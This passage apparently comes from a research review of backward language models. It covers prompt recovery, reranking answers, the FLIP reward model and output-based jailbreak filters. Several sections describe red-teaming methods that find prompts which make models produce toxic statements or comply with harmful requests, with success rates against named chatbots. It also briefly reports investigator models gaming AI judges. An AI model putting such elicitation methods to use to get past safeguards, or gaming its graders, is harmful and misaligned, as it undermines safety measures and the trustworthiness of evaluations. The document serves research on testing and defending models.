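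Skapars and colleagues also tested whether a preference for fluent prompts improves recovery when all the logits for one token are available. With prompts of up to ten tokens, it raised exact recovery from 95.7% to 98.1% for text like the model's training data, but lowered it from 79.5% to 75.3% for random tokens. Such a preference misleads the search when the actual prompt is not the kind of text it favours. The effect is small in this test because the logits alone nearly determine the prompt. When only the output text is available, the preference has much more influence on which prompt the search returns.

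## What have backward models contributed to red-teaming?

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model fail, so that its developers can fix the failures before users run into them. A failure might be a toxic statement, a false claim or help with something dangerous. Red teams often know which outputs they want to prevent but not which inputs would produce them, so they have to work backwards from outputs to inputs.

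### Why start from the unwanted output?

The direct approach is to search over inputs. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for input-output pairs that together match a described failure. They explain that this is difficult because very few inputs qualify and because text consists of separate tokens, which a program cannot adjust gradually.

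A backward model narrows the search by starting from the unwanted output and writing text that might come before it. Its proposals tend to read naturally because it learned from ordinary text. Unlike GCG, the gradient-based search from the previous section, it doesn't need the target model's weights.

The prompt most likely to have preceded an output is often not the prompt most likely to cause it. Suppose prompt A leads to a toxic reply once in 1,000 attempts and prompt B once in ten, but people write A 1,000 times as often as B. By Bayes' rule, A is then ten times as likely as B to have led to a given toxic reply, and a perfect backward model would propose it ten times as often. Those proposals help show how ordinary users encounter the failure. A red team looking for the worst case would want B, so it needs a further step that favours prompts more likely to produce a toxic reply.

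### Reverse generation for chatbots

An early version of this idea appeared in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned a chatbot model, DialoGPT, to write the user's message given the chatbot's reply. The model wrote each message in normal reading order, without reversing the tokens.

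The team started with 38,472 messages from crowdworkers who had tried to provoke chatbots. They sampled ten replies to each message from each of three chatbots, and counted a reply as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. For 14,302 of the messages (37%), at least half of the replies from every chatbot were unsafe. After training on most of these messages, the reverse model generated 42,906 messages from the chatbots' replies, and 22,069 of them (51%) met the same criterion. The comparison favours the reverse model, because it worked from replies to messages already known to draw unsafe responses.

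Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also found a way to favour prompts like B. They raised the probability of words that become more likely once the reply is known, using this form of Bayes' rule:

P(x | y) / P(x) = P(y | x) / P(y)

For a fixed reply y, the ratio on the left is proportional to the likelihood P(y | x). Dividing by the prior therefore removes the advantage A gets from being common, and B's ratio is 100 times A's.

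The final collection contained 122,692 messages. The researchers report that they could use it to make chatbots much safer.

### A backward model against GCG

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models* (Pfau, Infanger and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, appears to be the first red-teaming study to use a model trained on reversed tokens. The backward model had 160 million parameters and guided a beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most promising after each step. The search started from a toxic statement and looked for text that could come before it.

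The main target was Pythia-160M, a small open model. Text found with the backward model's help made toxic statements more probable than text found by GCG did. It was also more likely to draw toxic responses from Llama 2, which the search had not targeted. One plausible reason is that natural text relies on patterns that all language models learn, whereas gibberish may exploit quirks of one network. This is at most a tendency, because Melamed's team found that unintelligible prompts can also work on other models.

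The paper's code repository describes the method as black-box, meaning it doesn't need the target's weights. But ranking prompts by how likely each is to elicit a toxic statement requires the target's output probabilities, which many commercial services hide.

The paper has two published abstracts, and the stronger one reports the results on toxic statements and Llama 2. The abstract on the paper's NeurIPS page says only that backward models can efficiently find natural prompts for specified outputs, and do so better than gradient-based methods. It describes finding prompts for toxic and incorrect responses as a promising application and does not mention Llama 2. Neither abstract gives a success rate, so the size of the advantage over GCG is unclear.

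The use of Pythia-160M also limits what we can conclude. It has less than half as many parameters as the main model in the original arrow-of-time experiments. It was not trained to refuse harmful requests, so making it produce toxic text is much easier than getting past a modern chatbot's safeguards.

### Investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used a larger target that has had such training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained a second model, the investigator, to write prompts that make the target produce a given output or behave in a described way.

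Li and colleagues first collected ordinary prompts and recorded the target's responses. They then fine-tuned another copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs to write the prompt given the response. Running the target is easy, and it produces training examples for the harder task of inferring a prompt from a response. They call the result a reverse model, but it is a forward model fine-tuned for backward inference, since it writes prompts from their first token to their last. Unlike the backward model of Pfau's team, it is fitted to a particular target.

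The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training reinforces whatever works best. The investigator writes several prompts for an unwanted output, and the researchers measure how probable each prompt makes that output. Training then makes the better prompt in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. (This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.)

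### Amortised inference

GCG has to run a new search for every unwanted output. With an investigator, most of the computation happens once, during training, and the trained model can then propose prompts for new outputs quickly. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses.

For an unwanted output y, the investigator's training aims to maximise

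average of ln P(y | x) + β₁ · H + β₂ · average of ln P(x)

The averages are over the prompts x that the investigator writes, and both probabilities come from the target model. The first term rewards prompts that make the output probable. The entropy H of the investigator's prompts rewards variety, and the last term rewards fluent text.

If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the total equals

ln P(y) − D_KL(investigator ‖ posterior)

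The investigator can't change ln P(y), so it does best when the divergence is zero, which happens when it draws prompts exactly from the posterior. It would then propose A ten times as often as B.

For red-teaming, the researchers gave more weight to success. In a test on ordinary web text, they set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. The ideal investigator then proposes prompts in proportion to

P(y | x)^1.67 · P(x)^0.17

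It would choose B about 680 times as often as A. So the method starts from an approximation of the posterior, but later training moves it away by design.

### The Frank–Wolfe step

Reinforcement learning tends to make an investigator repeat whichever trick works first and miss the target's other weaknesses. For example, some of Li's investigators mostly learned to include the unwanted text in the prompt and ask the target to repeat it.

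A lack of variety can make the search fail entirely. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) used reinforcement learning to train prompt generators. A classifier rated 31% of the target's responses to their prompts as toxic, compared with under 1% of the target's ordinary output. When the researchers removed the reward for diversity, the generator produced prompts made almost entirely of two words, and none of the responses were toxic.

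Li and colleagues encourage variety with a method based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation procedure from 1956. They train several investigators in turn, and from the second round on, the reward for a prompt is

ln P(y | x) − λ · ln P_earlier(x | y)

P_earlier is the probability that the mixture of earlier investigators would write the same prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Prompts that rely on tricks the earlier investigators already use get a lower reward, which trains the new investigator to find different ones. The final system is a mixture of the investigators from all rounds.

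### Success rates

The researchers tested the system on four kinds of failure by the target: producing a given harmful statement word for word, complying with a harmful request, supporting a common misconception, and showing signs of a described psychological disorder. The table gives the success rate after each stage of training.

| Test | Reverse model alone | After reinforcement learning | Full Frank–Wolfe mixture |
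|---|---|---|---|
| 574 harmful statements | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| 50 harmful requests | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| 3,600 misconceptions | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 3,804 disorder descriptions | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

The paper's headline figures are 100% for harmful requests and 85% for hallucinations, its term for the misconceptions. Elsewhere it gives 98% for harmful requests, a difference of one request out of 50.

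In all these results, the investigator had 25 prompts per test case. For the harmful statements and requests, the researchers used the target's probabilities to choose the best of the 25. For the misconceptions, they counted a test case as a success if any of the 25 prompts worked, so the 85% is not the share of the target's answers that supported the misconception. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7% would produce the 85%.

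Some of the successes are also less serious than they sound. In all of the paper's four examples for the harmful statements, the prompt already contains the statement. In one of its two misconception examples, the prompt sets up an obviously fictional scene and the target continues the fiction. The researchers acknowledge that the AI judge for harmful requests sometimes counts harmless answers as successes, and that their investigators learned to exploit AI judges in some cases.

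Li and colleagues say their method significantly outperforms GCG, which scored 57% on harmful statements and 56% on harmful requests. But GCG's scores come from an earlier study of Llama 2 with different test cases, so they are not directly comparable to Li and colleagues' results. Another existing method also reached 100% on the harmful requests.

### The reverse model or the later training?

How much the reverse model contributes depends on the type of failure. For misconceptions, the reverse model on its own gets within four percentage points of the full system. For harmful statements, it almost always fails, and reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the success. The researchers point out that these statements are very different from the ordinary responses the reverse model trained on. The target's training to refuse harmful requests is probably another reason.

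The misconception result may reflect the target more than the reverse model. That test compares the system only with its own earlier stages, so we do not know how often the target would support a misconception if someone just asked it the relevant question 25 times.

The Frank–Wolfe step increases the variety of the prompts more than their success rate. For harmful statements, reinforcement learning lowered the entropy of the prompts from 0.354 to 0.107. The final mixture raised it to 3.416, while the success rate fell by about one percentage point. For misconceptions, pooling the prompts from three rounds raised the success rate to 93% but also tripled the number of attempts.

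The best evidence for working backwards comes from an experiment on ordinary chat responses. Given a description of a behaviour, the investigator first writes a response that would show it, then a prompt that would produce that response. The researchers compared this two-step method with training the investigator to go straight from the description to a prompt. An AI verifier estimated the probability that the target's response met the description. The geometric average of these probabilities was 50% for the two-step method, 46% for the original prompts, and 32% for the direct method, which was no better than without reinforcement learning.

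The reverse model's training data also matters. For the harmful requests, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that may include attacks people had already invented. The researchers repeated the experiment with UltraChat, which contains only synthetic conversations, and also tried the resulting prompts on other models.

| Model tested | Success with WildChat | Success with UltraChat |
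|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the original target) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, with the attack as a system prompt | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with the attack as a user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning made up for the less realistic data when the target was the model used in training, but not when it was another model. Much of the limited success against GPT-4o and Claude therefore seems to depend on what the reverse model learned from real users.

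Li and colleagues do not report what happens if reinforcement learning starts from an ordinary model, without the reverse stage. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained investigators from an ordinary chat model and still found successful prompts, so the reverse stage is not essential. It may help mainly by providing a better starting point, because reinforcement learning makes little progress when nearly every attempt fails. One of Li's co-authors describes this problem in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, and newer work by that group addresses it with a smoother reward for rare behaviours.

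None of these later investigators reads text backwards. Li's experiments do not include a model trained on reversed tokens, so they do not show whether one would be a better starting point than a fine-tuned forward model. Suhail and colleagues and Nando Tezoh and colleagues use their newer backward models to recover prompts or find readable ones.

Backward prediction may also help make models harder to attack. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) added it to the training of forward models, and the GCG attack succeeded less often against every resulting version than against a normally trained model.

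### Are backward models themselves safe?

A backward model can also produce harmful text itself. Yin and colleagues report that LEDOM wrote detailed instructions for making a fictional drug in response to a prompt they say would usually trigger a forward model's safeguards. They warn that safety measures designed for forward models may not work on backward ones, and recommend training and content filters that account for direction.

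The LEDOM paper gives one example as evidence and does not report giving an equivalent prompt to LEDOM's forward counterpart. It also describes no safety training for either model. LEDOM may have complied only because nobody had trained it to refuse, in which case the forward model might have done the same.

A separately trained backward model still needs its own safety training, because safety training changes only the weights of the model that receives it. Filters are easier to reuse, because a program can put the finished output into normal reading order before checking it. But a filter that checks text while the model is writing would receive the end of the text first.

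Researchers could better test whether safety training carries over by using a network trained in both directions, like the one Yerram's team built. They could train it to refuse harmful requests when it runs forwards, then check whether it also refuses when it runs backwards.

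## Can scoring the question given the answer pick out better answers?

A language model may answer a question correctly in only one of several attempts, so it helps to have a way to pick out the right one. Best-of-N reranking samples N answers, scores each one and keeps the answer with the highest score. The simplest score is the probability the model itself gives the answer. Backward scoring instead uses the probability of the question given the answer. Neither score requires human ratings or an answer key.

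### What the backward score rewards

Yin and colleagues combine the forward and backward scores using a weight λ between 0 and 1. For a question x and an answer y, the combined score is

(1 − λ) · ln P(y | x) + λ · ln P(x | y)

Applying Bayes' rule to ln P(x | y), and dropping ln P(x) because the question is the same for every answer, leaves

ln P(y | x) − λ · ln P(y)

P(y) is the probability of the answer when the question is unknown. Its logarithm is negative, so subtracting it raises every score, and raises the scores of unusual answers most. Generic answers, which fit many questions, therefore fall in the ranking.

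The table illustrates this with invented probabilities for three answers to "What causes the tides?"

| Answer | P(y given x) | P(y) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on several factors. | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| The Moon's gravity. | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | 0.00 | 4.61 |
| The Moon's magnetic field. | 0.002 | 0.00001 | −6.21 | −0.46 | 5.30 |

The vague answer has the highest forward score. The correct answer overtakes it once λ exceeds 0.15. Above 0.70, the false answer scores highest because it is so rare outside this question. Backward scoring favours answers that are specific to the question, whether or not they are true.

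The idea predates large language models. In noisy-channel translation, a program translating French into English treats the French sentence x as a garbled version of an English sentence y, and looks for the y with the highest P(x | y) · P(y). Yin and colleagues call their score a noisy-channel method, but it penalises common answers, whereas multiplying by P(y) in the classic version favours common, fluent sentences.

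Research on chatbots is a closer precedent. Yerram and colleagues cite work from 2016 onwards that made replies more varied by choosing those with high mutual information with the user's message. For a single message x and reply y, this is ln P(y | x) − ln P(y), which is the score at λ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues at Apple point to another possible benefit, in multiple-choice tests. If "dog" and "puppy" are both good answers, a forward model splits the probability between them. Suppose it gives each 0.3 and gives "cat" 0.4. If the test offers only "puppy" and "cat", the model picks "cat", even though "dog" and "puppy" have a combined probability of 0.6. Backward scoring avoids this, because the probability of the question given "puppy" does not fall when "dog" is also a good answer.

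A forward model can calculate the same score without backward inference, by comparing the probability of the answer with and without the question. *System X* (2026) does this to rank 100 possible replies in customer-service conversations. Raw likelihood strongly favoured replies such as "is there anything else I can help you with?" Using raw likelihood alone, one of its models ranked the true reply first in only 2.2% of cases and among the top ten in 22%, compared with 1% and 10% for random guessing.

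If all the models were perfect, this method and a backward model would give identical rankings. A backward model can therefore help only if it estimates P(x | y) more accurately than a forward model does.

### Choosing among 16 answers

Yerram and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Indian Institute of Science, tested whether it does in work released in December 2024. Their time reversed language models, or TRLMs, come in three kinds:

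- TRLM-Ba is a backward model trained from scratch.
- TRLM-Fo is an ordinary forward model that reads the answer, then the phrase "is the answer to", and scores the question.
- TRLM-FoBa trained on both token orders and can score in either.

Comparing TRLM-Fo with a conventional forward score shows the effect of scoring the question instead of the answer, while a comparison with TRLM-Ba shows the effect of training on reversed text.

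The main test used the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 answers to each question, and each method chose one. GPT-4 then judged whether the chosen answer was better than GPT-4's own. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. The researchers repeated the test with answers from two open Mixtral models.

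| Score used to choose the answer | Gemini Pro 1.0 | Mixtral 8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question given answer, backward-trained (TRLM-Ba) | 32.44 | 31.84 | 44.13 |
| Question given answer, forward-trained (TRLM-Fo) | 29.19 | 31.95 | 42.07 |
| Answer given question, by the model that wrote it | 27.05 | 30.74 | 43.56 |
| Answer given question, by a separate forward model | 24.27 | 28.67 | 40.11 |

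(The win rates in the last column are higher because the opponent was Mixtral 8x22B, a weaker model than GPT-4.)

With Gemini's answers, having the forward model score the question given the answer, instead of the conventional answer given the question, raised the win rate by 4.9 percentage points. Training on reversed text added another 3.3. Selecting answers by the conventional score from a separate forward model was no better than taking a single answer from Gemini, which had a win rate of 24.38%.

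The Mixtral results are weaker. For the larger Mixtral model, backward training made no difference. For the smaller one, the forward-trained variant did worse than letting Mixtral score its own answers, and the backward-trained variant was only 0.6 points better. The standard error of the uncorrected win rates is between 1.2 and 1.5 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

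### Why forward scores help so little

Yerram and colleagues explain the weakness of forward scores by considering what would happen if training rewarded a model for high-scoring answers while limiting how far it could move from its original behaviour. The new probability of an answer would be proportional to

P(y | x) · exp(α · score)

where α depends on how far the model may move. If the score is the forward log-probability, this equals P(y | x)^(1+α). With α = 1, two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would end up at 0.69 and 0.31. The model becomes more confident in its favourite answer but ranks the answers in the same order. With the backward log-probability as the score, the result is P(y | x) · P(x | y)^α, which can change the order.

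They also prove that backward scoring can remove certain hallucinations. In their simplified theory, a forward model confuses questions that differ by one token. For example, it might answer "Describe the capital of Austria" with a description of Canberra, because the question is so close to the one about Australia. A backward model confuses only answers that differ by one token. A description of Canberra differs from one of Vienna in many places, so given that description, the backward model assigns the question about Austria a probability of zero, which rules out the wrong answer.

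The proof assumes that correct answers to different questions differ by at least two tokens. Short answers can break this assumption, since "Vienna" and "Canberra" may differ by only one token. Yerram and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is stylised and may not hold in practice.

### Finding sources and documents

The same method can find the source of a claim. Yerram and colleagues took articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, each with a few summary sentences, and for each summary sentence looked for the article sentence that best supported it. They measured success by how similar the two sentences were.

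They also used it to find documents that answer a question. In MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, each question comes with ten passages. NF-Corpus has 323 medical questions in simple English and about 3,600 documents, many full of technical terms. They measured retrieval with NDCG@10, which is highest when the relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results.

| What the model scores | Training order | Citation | MS MARCO | NF-Corpus |
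|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary sentence or question | Backward | 53.16 | 61.49 | 43.23 |
| The summary sentence or question | Forward | 45.00 | 54.46 | 48.08 |
| The article sentence or document | Backward | 7.62 | 52.07 | 3.95 |
| The article sentence or document | Forward | 9.33 | 53.00 | 3.89 |

In citation and medical search, the results depend almost entirely on which text the model scores. A model that scores documents gives high probabilities to those that are easy to predict, whatever the question. Scoring the question avoids this because the model predicts the same text every time, so the scores differ only in how much each document helps predict it. Yerram and colleagues likewise attribute the failure on NF-Corpus to scoring complex medical documents given simple questions.

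Training order matters less, and its effect varies by dataset. The backward-trained model did better on MS MARCO, and the forward-trained model did better on NF-Corpus. For citation, the result also depended on the search method. When the program scored the article with one sentence removed at a time, the forward-trained model did better, 37.90 to 36.33.

Yerram and colleagues compared language models only with one another, so the results do not show whether backward scoring is better than an ordinary search engine.

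### Reverse Reward in mathematics

Yin and colleagues used their backward model, LEDOM, to choose among solutions to maths problems, a method they call Reverse Reward. They first fine-tuned LEDOM on 100,000 maths problems with solutions. They then had three forward models specialised in maths write candidate solutions, and used the combined score from the start of this section to select one.

The baselines were greedy decoding, in which the forward model always picks its most probable next token, and a random choice among the candidates. The last row of the table shows results for a beam search that applies the score after every reasoning step. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

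| Forward model | Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Greedy | 42.0 | 81.8 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeekMath | Random choice | 40.7 | 81.1 | 8.97 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeekMath | Reverse Reward | 43.6 | 84.1 | 13.3 | 27.5 |
| QwenMath | Greedy | 78.0 | 95.6 | 16.7 | 55.0 |
| QwenMath | Random choice | 73.9 | 94.7 | 11.3 | 48.3 |
| QwenMath | Reverse Reward | 80.8 | 96.1 | 23.3 | 57.5 |
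| OpenMath2 | Greedy | 64.0 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| OpenMath2 | Random choice | 56.2 | 87.1 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| OpenMath2 | Reverse Reward | 65.0 | 91.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| OpenMath2 | Reverse Reward with beam search | 65.4 | 91.8 | 6.7 | 42.5 |

Choosing among complete solutions with Reverse Reward beat greedy decoding in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. The consistency is encouraging, but most of the gains are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, QwenMath improved from 16.7% to 23.3%, or from five correct answers to seven. The largest gain, 15 percentage points for DeepSeekMath on AMC 2023, is six problems out of 40, and choosing a solution at random achieves more than a third of that gain.

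The table doesn't show how much the backward model contributed, because the combined score includes the forward probability and there is no row for choosing by forward probability alone. It also lacks a comparison with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the candidates and needs no second model. The number of candidates is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 64 in one place and 4 in another.

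Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare Reverse Reward with trained verifiers, models that learn to recognise correct solutions from labelled examples. They argue that the comparison is difficult because their method needs no labelled data. But LEDOM learned from 100,000 worked solutions, even if nobody labelled candidate solutions as right or wrong.

In one of their examples, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. At 40%, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. QwenMath's most probable solution has her continue where she left off and arrives at 140 minutes. Reverse Reward chose a solution that adds 40, 20 and 100 minutes to get the correct answer of 160. The wrong solution leaves out that she has to begin again, which makes that part of the question harder to predict.

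An arithmetic error would be harder to catch, because a solution that added 40, 20 and 100 and got 150 would still contain everything needed to reconstruct the question.

Yin and colleagues also give a formal proof that their score penalises hallucinations. They assume that a correct answer and a hallucinated one have about the same forward probability, and that the question is less probable given the hallucinated answer. The correct answer then gets the higher combined score. This follows immediately from these assumptions, so the proof adds little evidence.

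The proof assumes that the question is less probable given the hallucinated answer. By Bayes' rule, when two answers have the same forward probability, this is true only if the hallucinated answer is more probable on its own. The proof therefore covers generic hallucinations but not unusual ones, such as the claim about the Moon's magnetic field. The main evidence that real hallucinations meet this condition is selected examples, such as Carla's download.

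### Guessing the instruction with FLIP

Reverse Reward and the TRLM scores require access to a model's probabilities. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) describes FLIP, a method that needs only text. An ordinary forward model reads a response and guesses the instruction that produced it. The response's score is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction.

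The similarity measure is F1, which here is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the model guesses "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". Ignoring articles, the instruction has six words and the guess has nine, with four in common, so F1 is 8/15 = 0.53. Measures based on meaning did worse in the team's tests, one slightly and the others by a wide margin. One likely reason is that they can treat a related request as almost the same as the original.

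A reward model scores responses, and its scores can be used to rank them or guide training. The researchers wanted one that works with small language models. They used 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters to compare FLIP with prompting the same models to act as judges. The judges rated each response from 1 to 10, compared responses in pairs, or picked the best from the whole list.

The test was RewardBench2, where the model has to pick the best of four responses, so random guessing scores 25%. The table compares FLIP with the highest-scoring kind of judge in each category.

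| Category | FLIP | Best judge | FLIP, valid outputs only | Best judge, valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6 | 27.3 | 61.3 | 40.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9 | 20.0 | 30.7 | 29.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 23.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 21.2 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that FLIP achieves an average relative improvement of 79.6% over judges. FLIP averages 34.5%, while the three kinds of judge average between 17.3% and 21.0%.

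The judges score below chance partly because ties and outputs in the wrong format count as errors. The last two columns exclude these, and most of FLIP's advantage then disappears, except on the test of staying on topic. Wang and colleagues defend counting them as errors because a program that receives no usable score cannot rank anything. This is reasonable for practical use, but the headline figure then partly measures how reliably small judges produce a verdict.

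FLIP is strongest at detecting off-topic responses, as the derivation suggests. It can also catch some factual errors. One instruction was to list 20 animated films from the 1990s, and a response included several from the 2000s. From that response, the model generated an instruction about films from 1991 to 2005, and the F1 score was 0.186, compared with 0.381 for a correct list. But an error has little effect on the score if it doesn't change which question the response appears to answer.

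### Using FLIP to improve answers

Wang and colleagues also used FLIP for best-of-N reranking. They sampled 16 responses to each of 300 instructions per benchmark. Accuracy rose from 23.7% with one response to 27.1% with 16 on competition maths problems, and from 54.0% to 62.5% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Counting the words the response itself shared with the instruction did not help on either test, so guessing the instruction is essential.

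In another experiment, they used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its average over five benchmarks was 62.3% before training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter scorer, it rose to 64.6% using FLIP and 63.5% using a judge. With a 4-billion-parameter scorer, it rose to 64.9% using FLIP and 64.1% using a judge.

Repeating the instruction in a response could earn a high FLIP score, but the model trained with FLIP did not learn to do this. The share of responses that repeated the whole instruction fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that paraphrased it barely changed. When the researchers added a paraphrased instruction or an appeal for a high score to bad responses, accuracy fell, but FLIP still did better than the judges.

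Some other scorers are more accurate than FLIP. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, the best kind of judge beat FLIP on factual accuracy (32.9% to 27.9%) and maths (36.1% to 26.3%). Trained reward models do better still. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million human and AI preferences, scores 71.6% on maths and 58.0% on factual accuracy, while FLIP with a general model of the same size scores 26.3% and 28.4%.

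Wang and colleagues left out two parts of RewardBench2 because FLIP does not suit them. In one, the answers are single words, so nobody could infer the instruction from them. In the other, the correct response is to refuse an unsafe request. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" fits thousands of requests, so any backward score would tend to rank it below an answer that complies.

### When is backward training worth it?

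TRLM-FoBa, the network trained on both token orders, gives a cleaner test of reading direction because it scores in both directions with the same weights. The table shows how many points scoring the question backwards gains over scoring it forwards, first with two separately trained models and then with TRLM-FoBa.

| Task | Two separate models | One network, run both ways |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, Gemini Pro 1.0 | +3.25 | +0.63 |
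| AlpacaEval, Mixtral 8x22B | −0.11 | +3.15 |
| AlpacaEval, Mixtral 8x7B | +2.06 | +1.40 |
| Citation, scoring each sentence | +8.16 | +2.83 |
| MS MARCO | +7.03 | +3.38 |
| NF-Corpus | −4.85 | −6.35 |

Nine of the twelve differences favour reading backwards, so it probably has a real advantage on some tasks. On NF-Corpus, both comparisons favour reading forwards, and it is unclear why. The prompts also differed between the two directions, and better wording might have improved the results for either.

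Work on code relies on prompted forward models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, found that choosing programs by forward likelihood alone tends to favour degenerate ones, so they added the likelihood of the instruction given the program. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a variation that generates an instruction for every candidate program, then measures each program's probability under these instructions. This can show whether a program fits the original instruction better than the generated ones, using only forward probabilities.

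The other studies of backward models do not settle whether backward training is necessary. Yin's team did not test a forward model prompted to score the question given the answer, and neither did the Apple team in its main multiple-choice comparison. Their results could therefore come from scoring the question alone, without any help from backward training.

A prompted forward model is the sensible first choice for most uses because it requires no new training and developers can use a much larger model than they could afford to train backwards. None of these studies compares a small backward model with a much larger forward one, the choice most developers would face. Training a backward model makes more sense for a task like MS MARCO, where the advantage was several points and a search service could reuse the same scorer millions of times. If a model's provider hides its probabilities, FLIP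 is an option for long answers. If a trained reward model already exists for the task, it will probably judge correctness better than FLIP.

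## Can reasoning from output to prompt detect unsafe or hidden behaviour?

A model's reply can reveal a request that was hidden in the prompt. If someone disguises a request for burglary advice as part of a film script, the reply still contains burglary advice, and a model that works backwards from the reply may guess the real request. Researchers have used this idea to block harmful requests, and related methods to work out which hidden instructions a model was following. Only one of these studies, a test of a safety filter, includes a backward-trained model.

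### The TRLM safety filter

Many chatbots have an input filter that checks each request before the model answers it. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past such safeguards. Yerram and colleagues add a second check that uses one of their time reversed language models (TRLMs):

1. The input filter checks the user's question and rejects it if it seems unsafe.
2. Otherwise, the chatbot writes a reply, which the user does not see yet.
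3. The TRLM generates several questions that could have produced this reply.
4. The same input filter checks each generated question.
5. If the number of unsafe questions exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the reply.

A prior that favours ordinary questions is useful here, though it can be a problem when the aim is to recover the actual prompt. A jailbreak may be a long text that almost nobody would write, so a model trained on ordinary text is more likely to suggest a plain question that fits the same reply. The input filter has a better chance of recognising that question as harmful.

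The researchers used GPT-3.5 as the input filter and tested the second check on four sets of questions. Two sets contain harmful questions that the input filter had passed:

- Human annotators had judged 43 of 100 questions in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, to be harmful. The input filter missed 25.58% of them, which is 11 questions.
- The other harmful set consists of jailbreaks from the same benchmark. The paper gives its size as both 72 and 68, but the reported percentages fit only 72.

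One safe set contains 48 questions that GPT-4 wrote to look unsafe, and the other contains 49 ordinary questions from AlpacaEval. The table shows the results for two TRLMs without instruction training, one trained on reversed text and one on normal text.

| TRLM | Threshold | Missed, 11 harmful questions | Missed, 72 jailbreaks | False alarms, unsafe-looking | False alarms, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
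| Backward | 2 | 18% | 53% | 0% | 8% |
| Backward | 4 | 27% | 65% | 0% | 2% |
| Backward | 6 | 27% | 69% | 0% | 2% |
| Forward | 2 | 0% | 36% | 17% | 2% |
| Forward | 4 | 36% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| Forward | 6 | 45% | 71% | 6% | 0% |

At a threshold of 4, the backward model missed 3 of the 11 harmful questions and 47 of the 72 jailbreaks. With only 11 harmful questions, the difference between a 27% and a 36% miss rate is one question.

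The input filter missed 72 of the 472 harmful question–reply pairs from the jailbreak attacks, or 15%. These are the hardest cases, because the filter caught the rest. Adding the backward model at a threshold of 4 would reduce the number missed to 47, or 10%.

The backward model has only a small advantage over the forward model, although Yerram and colleagues conclude that it clearly outperforms the alternatives. The same threshold can make one model stricter than the other, so it is fairer to compare them at thresholds that produce similar numbers of false alarms. At a threshold of 2, the backward model missed 40 of the 83 harmful questions and raised about four false alarms on the 97 safe ones. At a threshold of 4, the forward model missed 44 and raised about six.

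The two models also raise false alarms on different questions. The forward model's are mostly on the questions designed to look unsafe, as expected. The backward model's are all on the ordinary questions, and it is unclear why.

Instruction training made both models miss more jailbreaks at every threshold. At a threshold of 4, the instruction-trained backward model missed 71% and the forward one missed 72%. The false alarm rates for the instruction-trained models are approximate, because the paper reports a rate of 1% on 48 questions, where a single false alarm would be about 2%.

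A stronger filter might make the second check unnecessary. When GPT-4 read both the question and the reply, it caught all 43 questions that the annotators had judged harmful, but it also flagged 19% of the safe ones. Yerram and colleagues used this GPT-4 filter to decide which jailbreaks were harmful, so the jailbreak results can't be used to test whether it is more accurate than their own filter.

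### Backtranslation with a forward model

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) described a similar defence ten months earlier. It prompts an ordinary forward model to guess the request behind a reply, choosing the most harmful if several are possible. The target model then receives the guessed request, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original request too. The target's own safety training therefore replaces the input filter.

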